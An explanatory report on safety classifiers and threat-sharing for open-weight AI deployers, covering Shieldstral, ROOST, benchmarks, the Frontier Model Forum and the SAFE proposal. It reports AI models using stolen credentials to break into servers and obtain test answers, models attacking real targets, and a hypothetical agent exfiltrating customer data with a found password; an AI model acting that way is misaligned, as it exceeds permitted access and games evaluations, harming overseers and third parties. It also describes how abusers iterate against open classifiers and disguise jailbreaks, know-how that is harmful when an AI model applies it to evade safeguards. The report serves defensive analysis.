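- **Document:** "What could I put in my brother's drink to make him ill?"

Shieldstral assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the deployer's software uses only those for "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the service would flag the message. Another deployer might set its threshold at 0.9 and let the same message through, or send messages that score between 0.5 and 0.9 to a person for review.

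Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends asking about one rule per call. A service with five rules that checked both messages and answers would need ten calls per exchange. It could instead list all five kinds of harm in the instruction and ask only whether the content is unsafe. That takes two calls per exchange, but the score doesn't show which rule the content broke.

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained their model to tell similar rules apart. They had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one, then trained Shieldstral on each text twice, once with a question whose answer was "yes" and once with a question whose answer was "no". This method produced about 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training samples. In one test of unfamiliar rules, adding these samples raised the F1 score from 61.1% to 84.4%.

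### Speed or an explanation

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. It takes a whole written policy and reasons about how it applies before giving a decision. Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B, from 2026, also accepts long policies but answers without reasoning. Anyone can download both classifiers under a permissive licence.

| | Shieldstral | CoPE-B-A4B | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 25 billion, about 4 billion of them active at a time | 20 billion or 120 billion |
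| Content | Text and images | Text | Text |
| Output | A score between 0 and 1 | A yes-or-no decision | Reasoning, then a decision |

Reasoning takes a lot of computing power because the model may generate hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each decision, whereas Shieldstral generates one. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard is hard to run on all of a platform's content. For its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on sensitive subjects and a reasoning model to examine that content. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

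In return, the deployer gets an explanation. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, shows how to ask the model for the number of the broken rule and a one- or two-sentence justification. A moderator can use these to answer an appeal or find a badly written rule. Shieldstral would return only a score of 0.80. But a plausible justification doesn't prove that the decision was right, or even that the model reached it for the stated reason.

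OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies written rules. Few small deployers have that many examples, so most would probably do better with written rules, especially for a new kind of abuse.

### ROOST and its tools

More than 45 AI specialists met in San Francisco in November 2024 to discuss safety tools for open models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers kept building the same tools and that many of these did not work together. In February 2025, François became president of a new non-profit, Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), which offers free tools that any company can run itself.

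ROOST's founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations, according to the launch announcement on PR Newswire (2025). The Manila Times (2025) reported that ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. Its dependence on large technology companies raises the question of who controls it.

The organisation does not develop classifiers. Through the ROOST Model Community, which it launched alongside gpt-oss-safeguard, it publishes guides to other people's models and holds regular sessions where users can question the developers. It also maintains two programs that act on a classifier's results.

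**Osprey** is a rules engine that Discord built and donated. A deployer could write a rule that suspends an account if the classifier flags 20 of its messages within an hour. Osprey can handle around 100 million events a day, and Bluesky runs it, according to ROOST's plans for the two programs.

**Coop** is a review console, based on a commercial product that ROOST bought. It puts flagged content in a queue, shows the reviewer the surrounding conversation and records the decision. It can also compare images with fingerprint lists and send reports to NCMEC. Coop automates some of the work IFTAS did for small Mastodon servers, but users still need their own reviewers and permission to use the lists.

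ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes an unnamed company with tens of millions of users that estimates it cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. That estimate is probably a poor guide for a hobbyist, who spends nothing on such tools and would have to maintain another server. Osprey and Coop did not yet work together when Coop 1.0 came out, and as of May 2026 ROOST had hired no full-time engineers to develop them.

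### Sharing rules in policy packs

A deployer with a policy-steerable classifier still has to write a good policy. OpenAI's guide recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and short examples close to the boundary. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, and warns against vague words such as "usually". A small company may have nobody who knows enough about eating disorders or terrorist propaganda to write a good policy on them.

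ROOST hosts policy packs, which are written policies that anyone can copy and change. The Christchurch Call Foundation contributed one on terrorist and violent extremist content. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced another with six policies, on subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI calls these policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt and translate them.

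Suppose a school's chatbot uses the shared policy on dangerous challenges unchanged, while a site for young climbers adds an exception for supervised climbing. Both avoid most of the work of writing a policy, and neither has to reveal what its users type. The climbing site can also read the rule before adopting it, unlike a subscriber to a blocklist with secret criteria.

Policy packs vary in structure, and ROOST advises users to check that a pack suits their classifier. A page written for gpt-oss-safeguard needs rewriting for Shieldstral, which expects a single question. Ponak reports that Shieldstral does better with detailed, explicit policies than with short ones, so a deployer who cut the page down to one line might lose much of its value. If the climbing site edits its copy and somebody later corrects the original policy, the site will have to notice the correction and copy it by hand.

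### What the benchmark scores mean for a deployer

In Mistral's own evaluations, Shieldstral averaged an F1 score of 84.9% on text, the same as the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard. Like precision, F1 depends on how common harmful messages are, so a deployer cannot expect the same score on its own traffic.

ToxicChat is probably the most useful of these tests for a deployer, because it contains real prompts that people sent to a public chatbot. Roughly 7% of them are toxic, and Shieldstral's F1 was 84.1%. If its precision and recall were equal, Shieldstral wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the harmless prompts. At those rates, a deployer with 100 harmful requests among 10,000 would catch 84 of them and flag about 119 harmless ones, so about 41% of the flagged requests would be harmful. That is good enough for choosing which requests a person should review, but automatic suspensions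 would affect many innocent users.

Artificial Analysis published its comparison in 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the tested classifiers, but Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It ran each classifier on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It did not test Shieldstral. One dataset, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 unsafe prompts. It is useful for detecting overblocking, in which a filter refuses harmless requests.

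Some classifiers in the comparison caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, and Artificial Analysis concluded that no single classifier was best for every product. Its headline score weights each dataset equally, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt, which makes the score less representative of ordinary traffic. The comparison covered only users' prompts, not chatbots' answers.

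### Following a rule and recognising harm

A classifier can recognise harmful content well and still follow a deployer's rules badly. Suppose the rule forbids physical violence and a message describes a kidnapping without any. Labelling the message "unsafe" would be correct on a test of general harm but wrong on a test of the rule. Ponak warns that a classifier may do well on ordinary benchmarks because its built-in judgement happens to match the tester's rules, and then fail when a deployer's rules differ.

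Calvi and colleagues built a test in which the content is always harmful but doesn't always match the question. In the physical harm category, six classifiers with fixed categories had F1 scores between 47% and 70%, while the four that accept written rules scored between 87% and 94%. Across the whole test, gpt-oss-safeguard reached 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The fixed classifiers were not necessarily bad at recognising harm, since their developers had not designed them for this task.

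This test is good evidence that Shieldstral can tell familiar kinds of harm apart. Every category was a conventional harm, so the test is weaker evidence that Shieldstral would enforce an unusual rule, such as a gaming forum's ban on discussing cheats. Language models also wrote and checked the examples, so real messages may be less tidy. Artificial Analysis gave each steerable classifier one broad safety policy, so it did not test different rules, and it named steerability as something future benchmarks should measure. *PolicyShiftGuard*, also from 2026, introduces a benchmark for image classifiers that adapt to different policies.

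### Other languages and disguised requests

Shieldstral's recognition of harmful prompts varies greatly by language. Calvi and colleagues give these F1 scores, in percent:

| Language | Shieldstral on prompts | gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts | Shieldstral on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| French | 85.6 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Arabic | 77.9 | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| Indonesian | 55.5 | 78.5 | 94.1 |
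| Less common languages, combined | 68.7 | 82.3 | 88.5 |

An abuser who writes in Indonesian might therefore get past a filter that works well in English. Mistral does not list Indonesian among Shieldstral's 12 languages, but the chatbot behind the filter may still handle it well. Checking answers as well as prompts would probably close much of this gap, although the two columns for Shieldstral are based on different texts and are not directly comparable.

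Mistral also warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on encoded text, text in an unusual alphabet and very long documents. Benchmarks with fixed prompts reveal little about these weaknesses, because a real attacker can keep rewriting a request until the classifier fails to flag it.

### How many deployers use these tools

Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that gpt-oss-safeguard had passed 40,000 downloads a month by mid-December 2025. An older classifier for sexual images had 90.5 million. These figures are a poor measure of the number of deployers. One company's servers might download the same file every time they start, while another company might download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. A count from one hub also excludes copies downloaded elsewhere, such as through Ollama.

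The named users of ROOST's tools are mostly social platforms. Bluesky uses Coop and Osprey, according to Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, and the messaging service Kyodo also uses Coop. These examples don't show that people who run open-weight chatbots have adopted the tools, and nobody seems to have counted how many have. A survey could ask deployers which filter they run, whether they check prompts or answers, and when they last updated the filter.

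### When everyone has the same blind spot

The main objection to shared classifiers is that everyone who uses one shares its mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. A common example is hiring. If every employer screens applicants with the same program, an applicant it misjudges is rejected by all of them, whereas separate programs would probably make different mistakes.

Suppose 20 deployers each use a classifier that misses 15% of harmful requests, and an abuser sends one request to all of them. On average, three deployers will miss it in either of these cases, but the risks are distributed very differently:

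| | One shared classifier | 20 independent classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one deployer misses the request | 15% | 96% |
| Chance that all 20 miss it | 15% | Practically zero |

Somebody who needs only one answer, such as a recipe for a poison, has a better chance against 20 deployers with different classifiers than against 20 that share one, because one of the different classifiers will probably miss the request. A shared classifier is more useful to somebody who wants to run the same scam through many deployers. It also hurts users with harmless requests, who can't get around a mistaken refusal by switching to another deployer.

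These odds are for a single attempt, but anyone can download an open classifier and test requests on it in private. If each rewritten version of a request has a 1% chance of getting through, about ten out of 1,000 will succeed, and the abuser can send only those ten. The owner of a closed service could have noticed the 990 failed attempts, but the deployers would have no record of them. Shieldstral's continuous score makes this testing easier, because the abuser can tell from a drop from 0.98 to 0.70 that a change is working. This is the strongest part of the objection, and it applies even if only one deployer uses the classifier.

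Supporters of open classifiers can offer three replies. One is that deployers write their own rules and set their own thresholds, so a request that passes an abuser's copy of the classifier may still be blocked by another deployer. This helps most with borderline requests. It does little against messages in a code that the classifier cannot interpret, because it will probably find no violation whatever rules it is given.

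Deployers can also combine classifiers. If two classifiers each catch 85% of harmful requests and make independent mistakes, flagging whatever either one catches raises recall to about 98% but nearly doubles the number of false alarms. Some evidence suggests that the two best-known classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, have different weaknesses. gpt-oss-safeguard did much better on Indonesian prompts, while Shieldstral scored 94% on attacks against groups of people, to gpt-oss-safeguard's 65%.

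But classifiers with different names may still make the same mistakes, especially if developers train them on the same public datasets. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research on older language models in which the training method predicted the direction of the errors. Models trained mainly to follow instructions labelled too little text as abusive, while models trained on human feedback to be cautious labelled too much. Two classifiers trained by the same method could therefore give the same wrong label.

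Deployers can save money by using a cheap classifier to decide which messages an expensive one examines, but the expensive one then never receives anything the cheap one missed. OpenAI limits this problem by choosing fast classifiers with high recall. Adding a tool that works differently may provide more protection. For example, Roblox's Sentinel, which ROOST also promotes, looks for suspicious patterns across a user's recent messages, so it might detect grooming even when each message looks harmless.

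The third reply is that a known blind spot can be fixed quickly. The maintainer of a policy pack can add a new slang term the same day. Correcting the classifier takes longer, because its developer has to collect examples, retrain it and check that it has not become worse at something else. Either correction helps only the deployers who install it.

### Versions, signatures and updates

Each version of a classifier on a model hub has a revision identifier, a code that changes whenever the files change. Two deployers can compare identifiers to check that they are running the same version. This is harder with modified copies that other people publish. Hugging Face's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B MLX 6bit* is a compressed copy for Apple computers. Its page lists the revision it came from and includes a warning that compression can change borderline decisions. The copy also omits the part that handles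 images, so a deployer who expected a complete copy would have no image filter.

A digital signature can show who published a classifier's files. The publisher computes a fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key. The deployer's software checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the files if anyone has altered them. This would protect deployers from an impostor who uploaded a sabotaged "Shieldstral" with a copy of Mistral's description. It would not show that the classifier is accurate, and an old version with a known fault would still have a valid signature. The publisher also needs to sign a dated list of current versions so that deployers can detect outdated ones.

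Deployers can install new classifier versions automatically or keep one version until they choose to change it. Automatic updates deliver corrections quickly, but a new version may score the same messages differently, so a threshold of 0.9 that worked well with the old version could miss far more harmful messages with the new one. François and colleagues count protection from unexpected model updates as an advantage of open tools. A careful deployer would run both versions on the same messages for a few days and compare the results before switching.

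A developer cannot recall an open-weight classifier after releasing it. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents this as a benefit of gpt-oss-safeguard. Permanent access protects users from losing their filter overnight, as the eight Mastodon servers did when IFTAS closed its scanning service, but a version with a serious blind spot could also stay in use for years.

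Deployers who never check for updates are the hardest to reach. People who left strangers' markers on their Ollama servers for months are unlikely to read about a new classifier. The developers of programs such as Ollama could include a filter and have the program check for a new signed version list every day. The program would only download the list, so no prompts would leave the machine. If the list expired or named a faulty version, the program could warn the owner and, if the owner had given permission during installation, replace the classifier. An owner who had turned off the filter or disconnected the machine would still get no update.

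## AI threat and incident exchanges: the Frontier Model Forum and SAFE

The largest AI companies tell each other about blind spots in classifiers through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and these six were still the only members in June 2026, when the Forum's director testified to Congress (Meserole, 2026).

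A far larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August 2026. SAFE would collect reports from almost any organisation willing to join about accidents involving AI agents, which are models that can act through other software.

### What the six companies exchange

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities are flaws that let somebody get around a model's safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and members can say who they think is responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons or attacking computer networks.

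Only members can take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The Forum had already shared information less formally, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum notified researchers at the other companies.

If Google's researchers discover that its model answers dangerous chemistry questions disguised as crossword clues, Google can send examples to the other five companies, which then use them to test their own models and train their filters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, such as testing models, detecting misuse and generating training data to close a known safety gap. A recipient could not use Google's examples to make its own model better at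 chemistry.

By February 2026 the members had shared details of security vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from a student or an attacker.

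In May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but gave no figures. Lantern, the child-safety exchange, publishes how many signals its members share and how many accounts they act against. Without similar figures from the Forum, outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks its members share with each other.

### Why the Forum stays small

A collection of working jailbreaks is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and each new member of an exchange adds to the risk that it leaks. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% with six members, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. An exchange open to everyone would be worse still, because attackers could join.

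A leaked jailbreak could do lasting damage to open-weight models, because it keeps working on each downloaded copy until the deployer adds a filter that catches it. This makes secrecy more important, but it also makes warnings more valuable to deployers. Secrecy matters most for methods that attackers haven't found yet, since hiding a jailbreak from deployers protects hardly anyone once criminals are trading it.

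US competition law also makes the members careful, because rivals that exchange information could use it to coordinate prices. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but they made an exception for information that reveals important business details or could affect prices. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, argues that this exception has left AI companies cautious. The exception probably matters little for the text of a jailbreak, but it matters more for account records, which can show how many customers a company has and how much they use its service.

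The Forum therefore built legal and technical safeguards for the exchange, and each new member probably adds legal work. But competition law limits what companies can share more than it limits how many can take part. A hundred small deployers exchanging jailbreaks would probably worry regulators less than six of the largest AI companies doing so. The small deployers would still want a lawyer to confirm this, and few of them have one.

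The legal risk increased in April 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently, and American companies have accused several Chinese developers of doing it. Distillation fits poorly in a safety agreement because the copier may not need to break into anything and much of the loss is commercial. Companies may also have to compare large amounts of user data to detect it, which FDD thinks could lead to antitrust prosecution.

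Small deployers may not share the members' interest in stopping distillation. Many of them run Chinese open-weight models. FDD lists the low cost of allegedly copied models as a business risk for American companies, but that low cost is an advantage for a start-up choosing a model.

### What reaches small deployers

A start-up that runs an open-weight model gets no warnings from the Forum's exchange, but it may benefit indirectly. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open-weight models, and the agreement lets them use shared jailbreaks to make later models safer. OpenAI could also use the jailbreaks to improve the next version of gpt-oss-safeguard. The start-up would have to wait for the new release and install it. Qwen is one of the three most common model families on exposed Ollama servers, but its deployers can't expect a safer version through the exchange because its developer, Alibaba,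 is not a member.

The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other "frontier" companies, which develop the most capable models. It was still working on this expansion in May 2026. In September, the February report was still the newest item about sharing in the Forum's list of latest news. The Forum also wants to share safety tools more widely, but considers some too sensitive to publish.

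Three of its members were also planning another small group. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Small deployers might be able to follow the body's standards, but they would not learn about new attacks from those standards.

### SAFE and the accidents behind it

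On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers and get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Ten days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked real targets during evaluations because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes both cases.

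NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with roughly two dozen founding members, and the alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August. That day the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published SAFE as a request for comments, a draft that anyone can criticise or propose changes to. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance, so the group proposing how to report accidents like those in July did not include the companies whose models had caused them.

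The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) takes its main idea from aviation, citing NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential system that helps the industry learn from its mistakes. SAFE would collect reports about both open and proprietary AI systems, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

Membership would be open to deployers as well as model developers, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Business customers, cloud companies, independent security researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could also join. Government agencies could participate only as "non-controlling observers".

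### One incident under the draft

Suppose a small company uses an open-weight agent to look for security holes in its own website. On Monday at 9 a.m. an employee discovers that the agent found a password in an old file, used it to log in to a supplier's server and copied the records of 2,000 of the company's customers. If the deadlines run from this discovery, the company would have to do the following as a member of SAFE:

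1. It tells the supplier as soon as possible.
2. By Thursday at 9 a.m., 72 hours after the discovery, it tells the customers about the "credible exposure" of their data.
3. By Friday, the fourth business day after the discovery, it sends SAFE a confidential first report.
4. Within 30 days it publishes a preliminary account of the facts, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent this.
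5. Within 90 days it provides an update on what it has fixed.

Cybersecurity Dive gives the 72-hour, four-day and 30-day limits, and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds the 90-day update.

The company would also have to preserve evidence, including the agent's prompts, tool use, permissions, and credentials. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, compares the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does. But a deployer that deletes prompts to protect its users' privacy will be missing some of this evidence.

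Under the draft, the agent's mistaken belief that the supplier's server was part of the test "may explain an incident", but the company would still have to report it. Members would also have to report certain near misses, which might include a case where the supplier's server rejected the password.

A company without security staff would find these deadlines hard to meet. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief warns that a deadline can lead to unreliable reports if it is set as though the cause were already known. The Forum's members have an interest in lenient deadlines, but the warning is reasonable. SAFE partly addresses this by asking for an initial report and a later public account.

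### From incident reports to rules

Suppose SAFE learns that agents at five other members also used passwords they had come across. It could recommend that agents start with no network access and connect only to machines on an approved list, two measures the draft already mentions. The draft also provides for practical outputs, which in this case might include:

- a reusable test that plants a password for a forbidden server and checks whether the agent's software blocks the connection;
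- a machine-readable policy, which is a file that the agent's software uses to decide which machines the agent may contact;
- a detection rule that alerts somebody when an agent tries a password that its task did not include.

If SAFE published these openly, a small deployer could use them without reporting anything or revealing its own traffic. They would make similar accidents less likely, but they would not stop an abuser who moves from one deployer to the next in a single evening. A DNS blocklist can list a machine soon after it starts sending spam, but SAFE might not receive its first report until four business days after somebody discovers an incident, and the public might learn nothing for a month.

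Neither SAFE nor the Forum has a feed that a small deployer's filter can query when a request arrives. Even if SAFE were much faster, it would miss a lot of what such filters try to catch. According to Axios, its members would report systems that access other people's computers without permission, breach confidential information, or keep probing a target after the operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. So a user who gets a chatbot to write a thousand phishing emails would probably not cause a reportable incident.

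The alliance's members have also contributed software that deployers can run themselves. Microsoft's PyRIT tests AI systems for weaknesses, Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing permission rules, and Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format for model weights. Like ROOST's programs, these tools can make one deployer safer, but they do not share its warnings with other deployers.

### Who would control SAFE

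NVIDIA had so much influence over the alliance that Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called the arrangement "a little troubling". On 2 September the alliance became a Linux Foundation project, which should make competitors more willing to contribute. But a company can still steer a neutral project by supplying most of the project's engineers or funding.

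The draft proposes independent governance in which no company or part of the industry controls the findings. That is a sensible aim, but a deployer would want to know who chooses the reviewers, pays them and stores the evidence. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a short critical commentary, objects that SAFE has neither an independent organisation to hold the data nor a governance structure. The Linux Foundation could perhaps hold the data.

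Reviewing the reports could be expensive, as human review was for IFTAS. If 120 members each reported one near miss a month, SAFE would receive 1,440 reports a year, many of them with long technical logs. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an organisation that can receive reports may lack the staff to act on them.

In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. The proposal had no launch date and no way to file a report, and SAFE does not appear to have launched by early December.

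### Legal protection for people who report

Aviation reporting has protections that SAFE lacks. NASA holds the reports instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules. Staff remove names before a report enters the database, and people who file qualifying reports can avoid penalties. TinyFish credits these protections for the more than one million reports the system has received.

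SAFE would keep reports confidential, but under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". In the example, the supplier could sue the company and ask a court for the logs the company had preserved for SAFE. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to join. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. His account is weak evidence of how companies will behave, because nobody had yet had to submit an embarrassing report.

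Full immunity would be unfair to the 2,000 customers, who did not agree to the test and may need compensation. A narrower law could bar the report itself as evidence but leave the original logs available to people who were harmed. Companies would then have some reason to be frank, because reporting would not leave them worse off.

The main US law in this area is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. FDD wants Congress to extend it explicitly to cooperation among AI companies. The act probably suits reports of stolen passwords better than reports of users asking for harmful medical advice. In April 2026 FDD was still calling for a long-term renewal of the act, so deployers should check that it is in force before relying on it.

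### Government exchanges

In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies could warn each other and the government about new threats. In February 2026 a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no timeline for establishing it.

The White House announced an AI and cybersecurity coordination group in July 2026, following an order President Trump issued in June. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws that advanced AI systems have found, so that hospitals, banks and energy companies could coordinate repairs. The group includes developers of open-source models, though the White House cyber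 director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them. This information might help protect a hospital's software, but it wouldn't help a chatbot's filter recognise an abusive request.

On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a jailbreak. Anthropic disputed the decision and described the jailbreak as narrow. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that government and industry lacked a shared factual basis and made up the rules as they went along. Hersman adds that channels for sharing information about biological misuse are even less developed than those for cyberattacks, and calls for an AI threat fusion centre to connect government with the frontier companies.

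Such a centre might help settle the next dispute over a closed model. With an open-weight model, the government would have to warn the deployers instead, and nobody has a list of them.

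## What open-model deployers could share, and how accurate it would be

Anyone building a feed for small deployers' filters would first have to decide what its entries identify. A mail blocklist contains addresses, but a deployer could also report an account, a prompt, a file or a trick.

### Seven things a report could identify

| Identifier | What an abuser must do to change it | What it reveals about users | Closest earlier case |
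|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Switch connections or rent a residential proxy | The household or company behind it, including innocent people who share it | DNS blocklists |
| Account or payment detail | Open a new account or get another card | Who the person is, and that a company suspects them | Lantern |
| Exact prompt, as a fingerprint | Change one character | The whole prompt, to anyone who can guess it | Exact fingerprints of email |
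| Prompt similarity code | Rewrite the request thoroughly | The subject, and possibly much of the wording | Rspamd's fuzzy fingerprints |
| Description of an attack pattern | Find a different trick | Little, if the author leaves out personal details | The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks |
| Model-file fingerprint | Make any change to the file | Nothing about the model's users | Feeds of malware fingerprints |
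| Generated file, as a fingerprint | Crop it or generate another | What somebody asked for, and sometimes a victim's face | The IWF and GIFCT lists |

The hardest identifiers to replace tend to reveal the most about people. A payment card, for example, takes some effort to replace, but reporting one to other companies marks a particular person as a suspect. A start-up with three employees lacks the trained investigators that Lantern's members have to handle such reports.

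Model-file fingerprints are at the other extreme. An attacker can get a new fingerprint by changing one byte of a malicious file, but then has to upload the new file and persuade people to download it. The fingerprints contain no information about users, so deployers could start sharing them with few privacy concerns.

Sharing network addresses requires more care. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) notes that privacy laws in the European Union, Canada and California treat network addresses as personal information. These laws make exceptions for cybersecurity, but only for sharing that is strictly necessary.

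Fingerprints of generated images can be nearly as sensitive as the images themselves. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reconstructed pictures from every commonly used kind of fingerprint. For abuse images, deployers would do better to use the charities' existing lists than to start their own.

Descriptions of attack patterns are probably the most useful entries to share. A warning about chemistry questions disguised as crossword clues applies to every user and every wording, so an abuser has to find another trick. But whoever writes the warning must leave out details that could identify the user whose messages led to it. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested whether language models could remove such details from security reports. The models removed more or fewer details when instructed to, but they could not weigh what a detail revealed about a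 victim against its value to the reader. A person should therefore check each description.

Attackers can read published descriptions too. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested a detector that compares requests with known attacks and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of the 20 after the attacker had studied its table of synonyms. Deployers reveal less to attackers if they each write their own rules from a plain description than if they all install the same published rule.

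### Why prompts are a weaker key than mail-server addresses

A mail server's address stays the same when its messages change, so every recipient can look up the same address, and one blocklist entry covers all the server's messages, including ones not yet written. A spammer can't simply make up an address, because the receiving server's replies would go to the wrong machine. A prompt, however, is easy to change, and a blocklist entry for one prompt covers only that prompt.

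A prompt is also poor evidence about the person who typed it. "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" could come from a worried parent, a nursing student or somebody who wants to poison a relative. If a thousand people ask it, that shows only that the question is common, whereas a machine that has sent spam to a thousand trap addresses has no such innocent explanation.

Prompt matching works best for jailbreaks that people copy from forums and paste with small changes. It is less useful against someone who wants working malware, because that person needs only one good answer and may use a prompt that no other deployer ever receives. Spam is easier to match because spammers need volume, so many recipients get copies of the same message.

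### Codes for prompts with similar meanings

A similarity code can recognise a prompt after somebody has reworded it. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, designed one for Microsoft, which runs several AI services that may not show each other their users' prompts. When one service suspects an attack, its software makes a code in four steps:

1. It replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders.
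2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One version uses 768 of them.
3. The software writes a 1 for each positive number and a 0 for each of the others.
4. It flips some of these bits at random. It keeps each bit with probability e^α / (e^α + 1), where α is a setting that controls privacy. With α = 2, it keeps 88% of the bits and flips about 92 of the 768.

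Other services make codes for their own prompts and count the bits that differ from the shared codes, as with image fingerprints. With α = 2, the codes matched paraphrased attacks with 92% precision and 95% recall, compared with 75% and 80% for an older method based on wording.

Those figures come from a test in which half the pairs of prompts were real matches. They imply that about 8% of the unrelated pairs matched by mistake. A deployer who compared one reported code with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would get roughly 800 false matches at the same threshold. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more paraphrases.

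In a more realistic test, Gill and colleagues hid the attacks among ordinary prompts in a log of 100,000 entries. The right entry came first in 79% of searches and was among the top five in 93%. This would help an analyst search old logs for an attack that another service had discovered. Filtering is harder because a filter must determine whether a new request matches anything. All the prompts were in English, so the test does not show whether an abuser could avoid a match by translating a request.

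The last two steps are necessary because text can sometimes be reconstructed from its embedding. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried this with texts of 60 to 80 characters embedded by commercial models. For the most vulnerable model, they recovered 47% of health-related instructions and 25% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) recommends treating leaked embeddings as leaked documents.

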